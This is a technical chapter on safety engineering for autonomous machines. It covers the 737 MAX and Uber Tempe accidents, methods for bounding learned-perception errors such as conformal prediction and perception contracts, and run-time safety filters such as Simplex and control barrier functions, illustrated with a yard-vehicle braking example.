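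Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The Ethiopian accident investigators' *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022) records that the left sensor's value reached 74.5° within three-quarters of a second, while the right sensor's never exceeded 15.3°. MCAS again pushed the nose down repeatedly. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* notes that the US National Transportation Safety Board contests the Ethiopian report.

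A gate on a single sensor could have caught the Ethiopian fault, because an airliner's angle of attack does not rise by almost 40° in under a second. The Lion Air sensor had a constant offset from the start, so its readings contained no such jump. Comparing the two sensors on each aircraft would have revealed both faults. After the accidents, Boeing changed MCAS so that it stays off when the sensors differ by 5.5° or more and activates only once for each high-angle event.

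The aircraft was supposed to warn its pilots of such a disagreement. But the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which the Lion Air aircraft did not have. KNKT concluded that the missing alert had also made it harder for mechanics to find the fault after the previous flight.

Boeing had rated the risk of a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category that allows a failure probability of up to 1 in 100,000. Under that rating, a single sensor was acceptable. The next category, "hazardous", allows only 1 in 10 million, which generally requires two sensors. KNKT estimated the sensor's actual failure rate at about one per million flight hours, but this figure is rough because it is based on a single failure in a young fleet.

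The lower rating depended on the pilots acting as the fallback. Boeing assumed, in line with official guidance, that they would respond within three seconds. On the flight before the accident, with the same faulty sensor, the crew pulled back on the column within that time but needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. They then switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Neither their manuals nor their training had mentioned MCAS.

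Switching MCAS off when its sensors disagree is sound because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The yard vehicle, however, needs its distance measurement, so if it has two lasers that give different readings of the gap, it has to act on the shorter reading or stop.

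## Bounding the errors of learned perception

Suppose the yard vehicle has a camera instead of a laser, and a neural network estimates the distance to the person from each image. The network's errors do not satisfy the assumptions of a Kalman filter, although a designer could still assign the estimate a variance R and pass it to one. The errors also lack the kind of physical limit that set-based estimation needs.

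Perception errors depend on the scene. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) simulated robots that follow a leader by camera. The errors were much larger and more variable when the leader was near the edge of the image, so a value of R that suits the centre is too small at the edge.

The errors also persist from frame to frame. Suppose the network misses the person in 5 per cent of images. The vehicle has 0.73 seconds to start braking, enough time for seven images at ten a second. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all seven would be less than one in a billion. But if the cause is a dark coat against a dark wall, it will probably affect all seven images, and the chance is close to one in 20.

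When the network misses a person, its output is the same as for an empty yard. Unlike with a wrong distance, the filter receives no reading, so it has no innovation to test.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reports that the road was dry and had street lighting.

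Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the finding that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. At 40 mph (18 m/s), a car travels about 100 m in 5.6 seconds. Even at the yard vehicle's braking rate of 5 m/s², it can stop from that speed within about 32 m.

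According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the system changed its classification of her several times. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter account of the crash, adds that the system reset its tracking each time, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. After each reset, the system still had her current position but had lost the earlier positions it could have used to calculate her speed.

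The laser from the earlier sections shows how much that history improves a speed estimate. It takes ten readings a second, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Two successive readings give a speed with a standard deviation of 2.8 m/s, which is too imprecise to tell whether someone is walking at 1.5 m/s. After a full second of unbroken tracking, the standard deviation falls to about 0.19 m/s, but an estimator that restarts every few readings never reaches that precision.

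*Blind Spot* reports that 1.5 seconds before impact, the woman was partly in the car's lane, and the system classified her as a stationary obstacle and planned to swerve around her. It then identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan. Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually. The human operator was looking away from the road.

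Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The general remedy is to keep an object's motion history even when the network changes the object's label. If the label is uncertain, the estimator can use a process noise covariance Q large enough for the most mobile candidate. The fault lay in how the system connected the frames, so a test that scored each frame separately could easily have missed it.

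### A bound near the training data

One way to limit a network's error is to assume that it changes gradually from one state to the next. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, start from the training points, where the true distance is known and the designer can calculate the network's error. They assume that within a radius r of each training point, the error changes by at most S for each unit of distance from that point. For a state x near a training point x₀, this gives

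|error at x| ≤ |error at x₀| + S · |x − x₀|

Suppose the designer photographs the person at gaps spaced 1 m apart, the network's error at these training points is at most 0.1 m, and S is 0.2. Every gap in between is within 0.5 m of a training point, so the error there is at most 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2 m.

The value of S must also come from measurements. Dean and colleagues take further samples around each training point, find the steepest slope, and add a margin because the slope may be steeper between samples. If the samples are a tenth of the radius apart, each training point requires about 100 samples with two state variables and about a million with six. The margin depends on an assumption about how smooth the error is.

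The bound applies only near the training data, and the network's own errors can drive the vehicle away from there. The designer therefore has to analyse the whole loop. Let E be the largest perception error and D the greatest distance from the training data. Let E₀ be the largest error at the training points and D₀ the distance that the vehicle would reach with perfect perception. Finally, let G be the controller's sensitivity, meaning the most that a perception error of one unit can move the state. Then

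D ≤ D₀ + G·E and E ≤ E₀ + S·D

Combining the two gives

E ≤ (E₀ + S·D₀) / (1 − S·G)

provided that S·G is less than 1 and D stays within r. (The published theorem omits the factor S before D₀, which is harmless when S is below 1 but makes the bound too small when S is above 1.)

With E₀ = 0.1 m, S = 0.2, D₀ = 0.3 m and G = 2, the error is at most 0.27 m and the vehicle stays within 0.83 m of the training data. With G = 4, these limits grow to 0.8 m and 3.5 m, and at G = 5 there is no limit. Making the controller react more strongly to its camera can therefore remove the guarantee even if the network is unchanged. Dean and colleagues construct examples in which exceeding the limit on G makes the loop unstable, so the condition is not always overly cautious.

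They tested the idea in the driving simulator CARLA, with images from a dashboard camera. Controllers designed to meet the condition stayed close to the training data. Conventional controllers, including one that combined a Kalman filter with linear-quadratic control, drifted away from that data until perception failed. The neural network needed about 30,000 training images for one fixed route.

For the yard vehicle, the weakest assumption is that the state determines the image. The same 8 m gap produces different images at noon and at dusk, or with a different person standing there. The designer would have to add these conditions to the state, which would multiply the number of samples required, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between conditions such as a red coat and a grey one. A missed person also breaks the slope condition, because the output jumps instead of changing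 gradually.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits the network's output directly. For each true state x, it specifies a set M(x) of outputs that the network may produce. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the two conditions that it must meet:

- **Conformance:** in every state of the safe set, and in every environment that the contract covers, the network's output lies in M(x).
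- **Correctness:** from every state in the safe set, the controller keeps the machine in the safe set whichever output in M(x) it receives.

Suppose the yard vehicle's contract allows the reported gap to be up to 1 m too short or 0.5 m too long. On a level road, the vehicle needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s under full braking. If the controller brakes fully as soon as the reported gap falls to v²/10 + 0.5 metres, then at 6 m/s it starts braking at a reported gap of 4.1 m. The true gap is then at least 3.6 m, so the vehicle stops in time.

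An engineer can prove correctness from the motion model and the controller, without looking at any images. Conformance has to be tested, because nobody has an equation for the images. The contract at least defines exactly what testers should try to refute. In the example, one missed person is enough to refute the contract.

During operation, the vehicle has access to the network's output but not the true state, so it needs an inverse contract, which gives a set containing the true state for each output. If the output is 8 m, the true gap under this contract is between 7.5 and 9 m.

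*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) tried this on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad and switch off its motors within about 5 cm of the pad's centre in each horizontal direction. A conventional program located the pad from a printed marker. Most of its error arose because the camera images and the quadcopter's position measurements were not synchronised. The learned part was the contract, a small neural network that produced an ellipsoid meant to contain the pad's true position. Training penalised the network for missing the true position and for making the ellipsoid large.

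The quadcopter landed if the ellipsoid was small enough, and otherwise flew closer and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while the same procedure without the learned contract failed in nine. However, ten successes in ten trials are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Sun and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the ellipsoid misses the true position, but the bound grows with the ratio of network parameters to training samples. Here the network had roughly 11,000 parameters and was trained on 5,000 samples, so the bound is probably too loose to be useful.

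Miao and colleagues extend this by making the controller act on the riskiest state in the set. For the reported gap of 8 m, that state is a gap of 7.5 m. This works if any command that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the others. That condition holds for a vehicle braking as it approaches a person, unless another car is following closely, because braking harder then lowers the risk of hitting the person but raises the risk of being hit from behind.

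They tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator on a cruise control system designed to keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front. Two networks estimated the distance and the lane position. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers made 54 scenarios, all of them safe when the controller received the true values. With the networks' estimates, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe. In the other 45, which had fog and rain, the car crashed or left its lane.

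The correction made 33 of these 45 scenarios (73 per cent) safe. The car took on average 2.8 per cent longer to finish than with perfect perception, so it did not become safe by driving much more slowly. In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the logs recorded the true state outside the set at some point. Miao and colleagues had learned the inverse contract from about 5,000 samples, and it held on 91.2 per cent of test data, whereas the proof of safety requires it to hold always.

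Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering controller, three with another and none with the third, although the networks and the weather were the same. This is probably because each controller takes the car through different states, so the network receives different images. If so, a measured conformance rate describes the combination of network and controller.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces an error bound with a chosen probability of holding. It needs no model of the network and no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The designer makes M calibration runs with known true distances and records one error for each. To allow a probability a that the bound fails, the designer sorts the errors and takes the

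⌈(M + 1)(1 − a)⌉-th smallest

where the brackets mean rounding up. With M = 99 and a = 0.05, this is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the 95th smallest error becomes the bound. Suppose it is 0.6 m. The error in the next run will then be at most 0.6 m with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

If the new run is no different in kind from the 99 calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 95 of those places, the error is no larger than the bound.

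Bounding errors with a small failure probability takes many runs. With a = 0.001 and 99 runs, the formula gives the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which does not exist, so the only valid bound is infinite. A finite bound requires at least 999 runs, and with exactly 999 it equals the largest error. Aviation uses a probability of 2 in 10 million for its protection levels, which would require nearly five million runs.

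A 95 per cent bound on single images could fail once every two seconds at ten images a second, and successive images are too alike to count as separate evidence. Suganda and Hu therefore score each trajectory once, by its worst error. Their bound covers the entire trajectory at once, but an hour of video from one trajectory still provides only one score.

The designer can account for missed people by scoring each miss as an infinite error. With 99 runs and a = 0.05, the bound stays at 0.6 m even if the network misses the person in four runs, because those runs occupy the last four places. With 999 runs and a = 0.001, a single miss makes the bound infinite. This is correct, because the runs then don't support a claim of 99.9 per cent.

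The 95 per cent is also an average, both over the calibration sets that the designer might have collected and over scenes. A particular set of 99 runs typically gives coverage that differs from 95 per cent by about two percentage points. If one run in 20 takes place at dusk, the network's error can exceed the bound in every one of those runs while overall coverage is still 95 per cent.

Suganda and Hu reduce this second problem by grouping the states by how close the leader is to the edge of the camera's view and calibrating each group separately. In simulation, the robots kept formation more often and tracked more accurately than with one bound for all states. This method requires more data, because each group needs its own 999 trajectories for a failure probability of 0.001.

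*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to an aircraft that must follow the centreline of a taxiway. The paper divides the aircraft's position into five ranges and its heading into three, giving 15 states. For each camera image, conformal prediction produces a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A "shield" then permits only actions (left, right or straight on) that are safe enough in every state in the set.

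The tests used a small simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. Compared with a shield that assumed perfect perception, the shield generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. At 99 and 99.5 per cent coverage, however, the sets often became so large that no action was acceptable for every state in them, and the robot got stuck. Part of the reduction in failures came from the robot stopping early. At 95 per cent, the robot got stuck less often and could complete the task more often than with the perfect-perception shield. Scarbro and colleagues do not study the fallback that a stuck aircraft would need.

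These probabilities come from a model that draws a new perception result at each step based only on the robot's true state. Because the model doesn't account for errors that persist from one step to the next, the true risk over 30 steps could be higher than calculated.

### Training against the harmful errors

Large bounds make a machine slow or leave it stuck, so designers also try to reduce the errors that matter most. Ordinary training penalizes a 0.5 m error equally in either direction. For the yard vehicle, overestimating the gap by 0.5 m can cause a collision, while underestimating it by the same amount delays the vehicle slightly.

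In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) calculate the future harm that would follow from a particular error in a particular state. They add this risk to the training loss and collect more training images in states where an error would do the most additional harm. States with just enough time left to act get the most weight, while states where a collision is already unavoidable get little, because a correct detection would no longer prevent it.

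They tested the method on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to detect other aircraft, in 1,000 encounters that would all have ended in a near mid-air collision without evasive action. Choosing the training images by risk reduced near mid-air collisions by 33 per cent compared with ordinary training. Also adding the risk term to the training formula brought the reduction to 37 per cent, but the risk term alone helped only slightly.

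Corso and colleagues count only missed aircraft as risky, reasoning that a false alarm does not cause a collision. That is less true on a road, where braking for nothing can cause a rear-end crash. They state that their method gives no safety guarantee, so a designer who uses it still needs one of the bounds above. The designer has to calibrate that bound after training, because a retrained network makes different errors.

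### When the conditions change

The counting argument behind conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and the new run were equally likely to have occurred in any order. In practice, according to Suganda and Hu, the controller, the perception software, the type of environment and the distribution of starting states must all be the same as in calibration.

The assumption fails when the weather differs from that in the calibration data. In the cruise-control study, a bound calibrated only in clear weather would have been based on nine safe scenarios and would not have revealed the 45 unsafe ones. Calibrating in mixed weather helps only while the mixture stays the same. Suppose 10 per cent of the calibration runs are in fog, and the network exceeds its bound in 30 per cent of foggy runs and 2 per cent of clear ones. The overall rate is 4.8 per cent, which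 is within the guarantee, but during a foggy week the rate is 30 per cent.

Less visible changes can do as much damage. Sun and colleagues trained their contract with one camera buffer setting and then increased the buffer, which made the images arrive later. The camera, marker and room stayed the same, but the share of measurements in which the pad was outside the ellipsoid rose from 0.19 to 11.05 per cent.

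A new controller can also invalidate the calibration used to design it. Suppose a driver always brakes 7 m from the person during the yard vehicle's calibration runs, and the designer uses the resulting error bound to build a controller that brakes at 4.2 m. At that distance, the person fills more of the image and may extend beyond its edge, so the network's errors may differ. Dean and colleagues warn that this shift can occur whenever designers use data from one controller to build another.

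Scarbro and colleagues face the same problem. Their calibration data were collected without the shield in control, so they do not claim a proven guarantee for the combined system. They suggest collecting new data with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee. A simpler approach is to fix the final controller and bound, then test them together on new runs.

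Adaptive conformal methods adjust the bound during operation instead. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, describe the standard rule:

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + γ(a − mₖ)

Here a is the target failure rate, aₖ is the rate used to set the bound at step k, and mₖ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With a = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each failure lowers aₖ by 0.0095, which widens the bound, and each success raises aₖ by 0.0005. These changes balance at one failure in 20, so over a long period the failure rate approaches 5 per cent however the conditions change.

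This restores the guarantee on average, but not for any particular person. Starting from 0.05, aₖ falls below zero after six failures in a row, and then the bound becomes infinite and the vehicle has to stop. Six failures take 0.6 seconds at ten images a second, and in that time the vehicle uses up 3.6 m of its 4.4 m margin. The rule also needs the true distance after each step to determine whether the bound failed, and a vehicle in service rarely has it. If the network misses a person whom no other sensor detects, the miss counts as a success.

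The standard rule also reacts the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. Wu and colleagues' version lowers aₖ further when the failure coincides with a more serious violation of the safety limits. On a standard test problem, in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, the share of steps outside the limits fell from 5.98 to 1.53 per cent at a target of 10 per cent. The average cost of the violations fell by about four-fifths, with some loss of task performance.

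These were simple simulated systems whose state the controller knew exactly. A violation rate of 1.53 per cent is also still about 150 violations in 10,000 steps. An adaptive bound is useful for gradual changes with small consequences, such as dirt slowly building up on a robot vacuum cleaner's lens. The yard vehicle should treat fog as outside its operational design domain until someone has calibrated the network in fog.

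## Overriding unsafe commands at run time

A learned policy can drive the vehicle into a person even when its perception is perfect, because training does not rule out a bad command. A safety filter checks each command at run time and changes or replaces any that would take the vehicle out of the safe set. Suppose for now that the vehicle knows its position and speed exactly, its brakes act at once, the road is level, and the policy never brakes. Hess and colleagues use this policy to compare three safety filter designs, all with the vehicle 8 m from the person and moving at 6 m/s.

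### A monitor and an intervention

Hsu and colleagues show that these designs share a structure. A monitor tests the policy's command, and an intervention changes any command that fails. Both depend on a backup controller. A command passes only if the backup controller could still keep the machine safe after the command has acted for one step.

To prove safety, suppose the backup controller can keep the machine safe from its present state. If the policy's command passes the test, the backup controller can also keep the machine safe from the next state. If the command fails, the intervention replaces it with one that passes. Such a command always exists, because the backup controller's own command passes. Switching to the backup controller therefore remains a safe option at every step, even if it is never used.

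The proof does not depend on the task, so an engineer can retrain or replace the policy without redoing the proof. Hsu and colleagues apply the argument to a robot exploring an unmapped building. Its safety filter rejects any command that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space it has already seen to be free. As long as the obstacles do not move, the robot never hits one, wherever the policy tries to send it.

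### Simplex

The idea of overriding unsafe commands at run time is older than learned policies. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented Simplex as a way to upgrade industrial and military systems while they run. They described a factory that never adopted a tested process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production.

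The usual protection against computer failure is to run copies of a program on several machines and take a majority vote of their outputs. This does not help with upgrades, because the old version always wins the vote if engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, and the new version wins even if it has a bug when they upgrade the majority. Sha and colleagues instead allow the old and new controllers to give different commands, as long as both meet the same basic requirements.

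In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. The system runs the fast program, which may reorder the list but not alter the items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program to sort the list instead.

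A braking command has no correct answer to check against, so Simplex checks the state that the command would lead to and rejects the command if the simple controller might not be able to recover from that state. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, treats Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

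The scheme works only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt or delay the simple controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) addresses this for neural networks by reserving cache and memory bandwidth for separate parts of the software, and tests the design on a pendulum and a small rover. Even with this separation, a wrong state estimate would cause errors in both the monitor and the simple controller.

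### Switching at the last moment

The simplest design leaves the policy in control until the state reaches the boundary of the safe set, then switches to the backup controller. With the largest safe set, the vehicle continues at 6 m/s for 0.73 seconds until it reaches the boundary, 3.6 m from the person, then brakes at 5 m/s² and stops just as it reaches them. A real design would keep some distance in reserve, which moves the boundary farther from the person but doesn't change the method.

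No safety filter can intervene later than this without losing the guarantee. However, the braking jumps from zero to its maximum, which is uncomfortable for passengers and may shift a load.

The designer has to prove that the backup controller keeps the machine inside the set, for example with Nagumo's condition. For a complicated machine, the provable set may be small, so the backup controller takes over often. *Real Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* reduces this problem by doing part of the reachability analysis during operation. For a pendulum with a limited motor, the verified region was more than twice as large as with an earlier approach. The calculation also ran on small embedded processors.

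### Braking early with a barrier function

A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. Let x be the vehicle's position relative to the person, so that x = −8 at the start, and let a be the maximum braking. The function is

h = −x − v²/(2a)

which is the gap minus the stopping distance. With a = 5, this is the function from the discussion of Nagumo's condition. That condition restricts the command only at the boundary, where h = 0. A barrier function restricts it everywhere in the safe set, by limiting how fast h may fall. Hess and colleagues require

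h' ≥ −2h

When h is large it may fall quickly, and as h approaches zero its permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero.

On a level road h' = −v + vu/5, as before. Putting this and h into the condition gives

−v + vu/5 ≥ 2x + v²/5

and solving for u gives

u ≥ 5 + v + 10x/v

At the start, the right-hand side is 5 + 6 − 13.3 = −2.3, so the vehicle need not brake. It reaches zero when the gap is v(5 + v)/10, which is 6.6 m at 6 m/s, and the required braking then builds up gradually. By the 3.6 m mark, the vehicle has already slowed to about 5.1 m/s. The braking peaks at about 4 m/s², at a speed of about 2 m/s, then eases off as the vehicle slowly approaches a stop.

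The same limit can be written as u ≥ 5 − 10h/v. While h is positive or zero, the right-hand side never exceeds 5 m/s². Because the brakes can therefore always meet the condition, h is a valid control barrier function.

The safety filter should change the policy's command as little as possible. At each step, it therefore solves a small optimisation problem, where u_des is the policy's command:

minimise ½(u − u_des)²
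subject to u ≥ 5 + v + 10x/v
and 0 ≤ u ≤ 5

This is a quadratic program because the quantity to minimise is quadratic in u and the constraints are linear in u. For the vehicle, the solution is the larger of the policy's braking command and the required braking. If the policy brakes at 3 m/s² when the required braking is 2 m/s², its command passes unchanged.

A robot with several motors needs a solver, but the problem keeps this form as long as the motion depends linearly on the commands, and solvers handle this form quickly. Wabersich and colleagues describe a racing drone that flew at 100 km/h while a safety filter of this kind, running entirely on the onboard computer, corrected the human pilot's commands.

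The factor 2 in the condition is the designer's choice. With a factor of 1, the vehicle would already be braking at 1.3 m/s² when it was 8 m away. With a factor of 20, it would not start braking until it was 3.9 m away, and the braking would then rise to over 4.5 m/s² within about 0.15 seconds, almost as abruptly as in the switching design.

### Searching for a way to stop

Both of these designs require someone to work out a useful safe set in advance. A predictive safety filter needs only a small one, such as the states in which the vehicle is at rest short of the person. At each step it searches for a plan that ends there. Hess and colleagues plan 30 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 1.5 seconds in all. The computer chooses 30 braking commands, each within the brakes' limit, such that

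- the vehicle never passes the person at any step,
- it has stopped by the last step, and
- the first command is as close as possible to the policy's.

This is model predictive control, except that the plan only has to show that the vehicle can still stop, not accomplish the task. The vehicle may never follow any plan to its end.

In the example, the safety filter passes the policy's command until the gap is 3.8 m. One more step without braking would reduce the gap to 3.5 m, too short for the vehicle to stop. The filter therefore brakes at about 1.6 m/s² for one step and then fully, so the result is nearly the same as with the switching design. The filter does not need a formula for the boundary of the safe set.

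The length of the plan limits the vehicle's speed. The plan covers 1.5 seconds (30 steps of 0.05 seconds), and braking at 5 m/s² for that long removes 7.5 m/s, so the design allows speeds only up to 7.5 m/s. At 8 m/s with a person 20 m away, the vehicle could stop in 6.4 m, but stopping would take 1.6 seconds, so the search finds no plan. A longer plan would allow higher speeds, but the computer would have to choose more commands at every step.

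A version that needs less computation, which Hsu and colleagues call model predictive shielding, omits the search. It simulates the policy's command for one step followed by the backup controller, and switches to the backup controller if the simulated machine does not reach the final safe set. The backup controller may therefore take over when a better plan would have made the switch unnecessary. This drawback does not affect the vehicle, because full braking is already the best emergency action.

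### Which design to choose

| | Switching | Barrier function | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First brakes in the example | at 3.6 m | at 6.6 m | at 3.8 m |
| Braking | jumps to 5 m/s² | builds up to about 4 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² for one step, then 5 m/s² |
| Computing at each step | check one inequality | solve a small quadratic program | plan 30 commands |
| Proof needed beforehand | the backup controller keeps the machine in the safe set | at every state in the safe set, some available command meets the condition | the machine can stay in the final set, and the solver finishes in time |

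The vehicle example favors the switching and barrier designs because the vehicle's largest safe set is known exactly. Wabersich and colleagues also compare the designs on the pendulum described earlier, where the safe sets differ in size. They command full torque in one direction for two seconds, then in the other, then in the first again, so that every safety filter has to intervene.

All the designs kept the pendulum safe. The switching design with a small hand-built set produced rapid jumps in the torque. With the larger set from the grid method, it intervened less often and the torque jumped less. The barrier design removed the rapid jumps, although its safe set was also small. The predictive design with 20 steps combined a large set with smooth commands, but it required several orders of magnitude more computation. Shortening the plan to two steps shrank its safe set and made it change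 the commands more than any other design.

Wabersich and colleagues also calculated an ideal safety filter that was given all the future commands in advance. It overrode commands for less than two seconds and could then pass the rest unchanged. Compared with this ideal, the practical designs performed much alike, because all of them must work without the policy's future commands. This suggests that the choice among them should depend mainly on what the designer can prove and what the computer can calculate in time.

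For a vehicle that moves in one direction, the barrier function is the best choice because the proof takes one line and the braking is gentle. A machine with many state variables and no known barrier function may need the predictive design. A machine can also use both. On one four-legged robot, a slow predictive planner chose the footholds, and a fast barrier-based safety filter corrected the commands between plans.

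### Too late between two checks

The switching design brakes at exactly 3.6 m only if it checks the state continuously. Suppose the computer checks every 0.05 seconds and the vehicle travels 0.3 m between checks. At one check the gap is 3.8 m, and the vehicle is still inside the safe set. At the next the gap is 3.5 m, and the vehicle brakes fully but still hits the person at 1 m/s. In the logs, this failure appears as a value of h that is positive at one check and negative at the next.

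The remedy is to test the state the command would produce by the next check, as the predictive design does. The drawback is that braking starts up to one step earlier, or 0.3 m at this speed. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics (2022)* derives such switching conditions automatically for more complicated machines. It starts from a function like h that proves the backup controller safe, and uses a Taylor expansion so that the run-time check takes little computation.

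A barrier function allows more time between checks, but that time is still limited. Hsu and colleagues show that with the condition h' ≥ −2h, the checks must be less than 0.5 seconds apart. Suppose they are 0.6 seconds apart and one happens when the vehicle is 6.6 m from the person, where the condition does not yet require braking. The vehicle then rolls 3.6 m and is 3 m from the person at the next check, which is too late. The 0.5-second limit ignores any change in h' between checks. This is harmless for the vehicle, because h falls more slowly as the vehicle slows down. For other machines, designers typically add a small margin to the condition, which makes the safety filter intervene slightly more.

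### Chattering

Chattering is rapid switching between the policy and the backup controller. It happens when the policy keeps pushing the state towards the boundary and the backup controller keeps pulling it back inside.

Suppose the designer allowed for slopes and worn brake pads by making the vehicle switch to full braking at a gap of v²/8 instead of v²/10. On a level road with new pads, the vehicle slows faster than the design assumed. After about four steps of braking, it is far enough inside the safe set for the policy to release the brakes for one step, and then the cycle repeats. At 20 steps a second, the brakes release about four times a second. A sign of this cycling is a command that jumps between two values at a rate close to that of the checks.

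The common remedy for rapid switching is to keep the backup controller active for a minimum time. Wabersich and colleagues used 0.01 seconds on the pendulum, which still left visible chattering. Half a second would stop the switching, but full braking for that long slows the vehicle by 2.5 m/s, whether or not this was necessary. In the extreme case, the backup controller never returns control, so a single intervention ends the task.

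A barrier function avoids the problem by changing the command gradually, but it intervenes sooner. Designers can also train the policy to avoid the boundary. Hsu and colleagues report that the safety filter intervened less often when researchers included the safety margin in a learning policy's reward. But the designer then has to retrain the policy whenever the safety filter changes.

### No command is allowed

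Suppose the person steps out from behind a forklift 3 m ahead of the vehicle. At 6 m/s, h is 3 − 3.6 = −0.6 m, and the barrier condition requires 6 m/s² of braking. The brakes can deliver only 5 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution. The solver reports this immediately, but the designer has to decide beforehand what the vehicle does when this happens. If the software passes on the policy's command, the vehicle does not brake at all.

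One remedy is to let the solver break the condition at a high price. It adds a quantity s, called a slack variable, and solves

minimise ½(u − u_des)² + ρs
subject to u ≥ 5 + v + 10x/v − s
with s ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ u ≤ 5

If the penalty ρ is large enough, s is zero whenever the original problem has a solution. Here s becomes 1 and the vehicle brakes fully, but it still hits the person, at 2.4 m/s. With this remedy the solver always returns an answer, so a violation no longer shows up as an error. The software should record every nonzero s, because a nonzero value means the guarantee no longer holds. Wabersich and colleagues warn that s may not return to zero, in which case the machine stays outside the safe set.

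A predictive safety filter that finds no new plan can continue with its last one, as in model predictive control. But that plan may be useless if the search failed because a person has just appeared in the vehicle's path.

Two conditions can also conflict even when each can be met alone. If a person ahead requires at least 4 m/s² of braking and a truck close behind allows at most 3 m/s², no command meets both. Slack variables let the controller choose which condition to break, but they cannot restore the guarantee. As with the person and the wall, the remedy is to combine the harmful sets beforehand, which requires a larger model that includes the truck.

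### A barrier that is not one

Designers often write down a plausible function and call it a barrier function without checking that the machine's actuators can satisfy its condition. Suppose someone decides that the vehicle should always keep a gap of at least half a second of travel. This gives

h = −x − v/2

The condition h' ≥ −2h then requires u ≥ 4(v + x), or four times the difference between the speed and the gap. In the running example, the vehicle first brakes at 6 m, its braking peaks at 4.4 m/s², and it stops without touching the person.

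The function is still not a barrier function. At its boundary, with a gap of 3 m at 6 m/s, keeping h from falling would take 12 m/s² of braking, and the vehicle can manage only 5 m/s². For a faster vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, this defect causes a collision. The rule first requires braking at a gap of 10 m, which is already the full stopping distance, and the required braking increases from zero. It exceeds 5 m/s² when the gap is about 8.2 m, and the vehicle hits the person at about 2.8 m/s even though it brakes fully from then on.

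If the solver finds no allowed command while h is still positive (about 3.5 m here), the barrier function is invalid or the model is wrong. Tests at 6 m/s would not have revealed this problem.

The remedy is to prove that every state in the safe set has a command within the actuators' limits that meets the condition. Sum-of-squares programming can do this for some models. For small models, a grid calculation can start from the designer's function and adjust it until it is valid. Wabersich and colleagues still list the search for valid barrier functions under actuator limits as an open problem. Hess and colleagues write that certifying a safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller it was meant to protect. In that case, the effort is better spent on either a predictive design with a simple final set or a smaller safe set with an easy proof.

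### Deadlock

A safety filter can keep a machine safe and still prevent it from ever finishing its task. Suppose a robot that can move in any direction has to reach a point behind a wide wall, and its policy always steers straight for that point. The filter applies the safe command closest to the policy's, which is to go straight ahead more slowly, because steering sideways would change the command more. The robot therefore slows down and stops in front of the wall, where the policy keeps commanding it forward and the filter keeps reducing the command to zero. This problem shows up as a large, lasting difference between the policy's command and the applied one while the robot makes no progress.

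A predictive safety filter does not solve this problem, because its plan only has to end safely and need not reach the goal. The planner has to choose a way around the wall, which takes a map and computing time, and the safety filter has to check the new route like any other. A simple addition is a timer that requests a new route or a human operator if the robot has not moved for some seconds.

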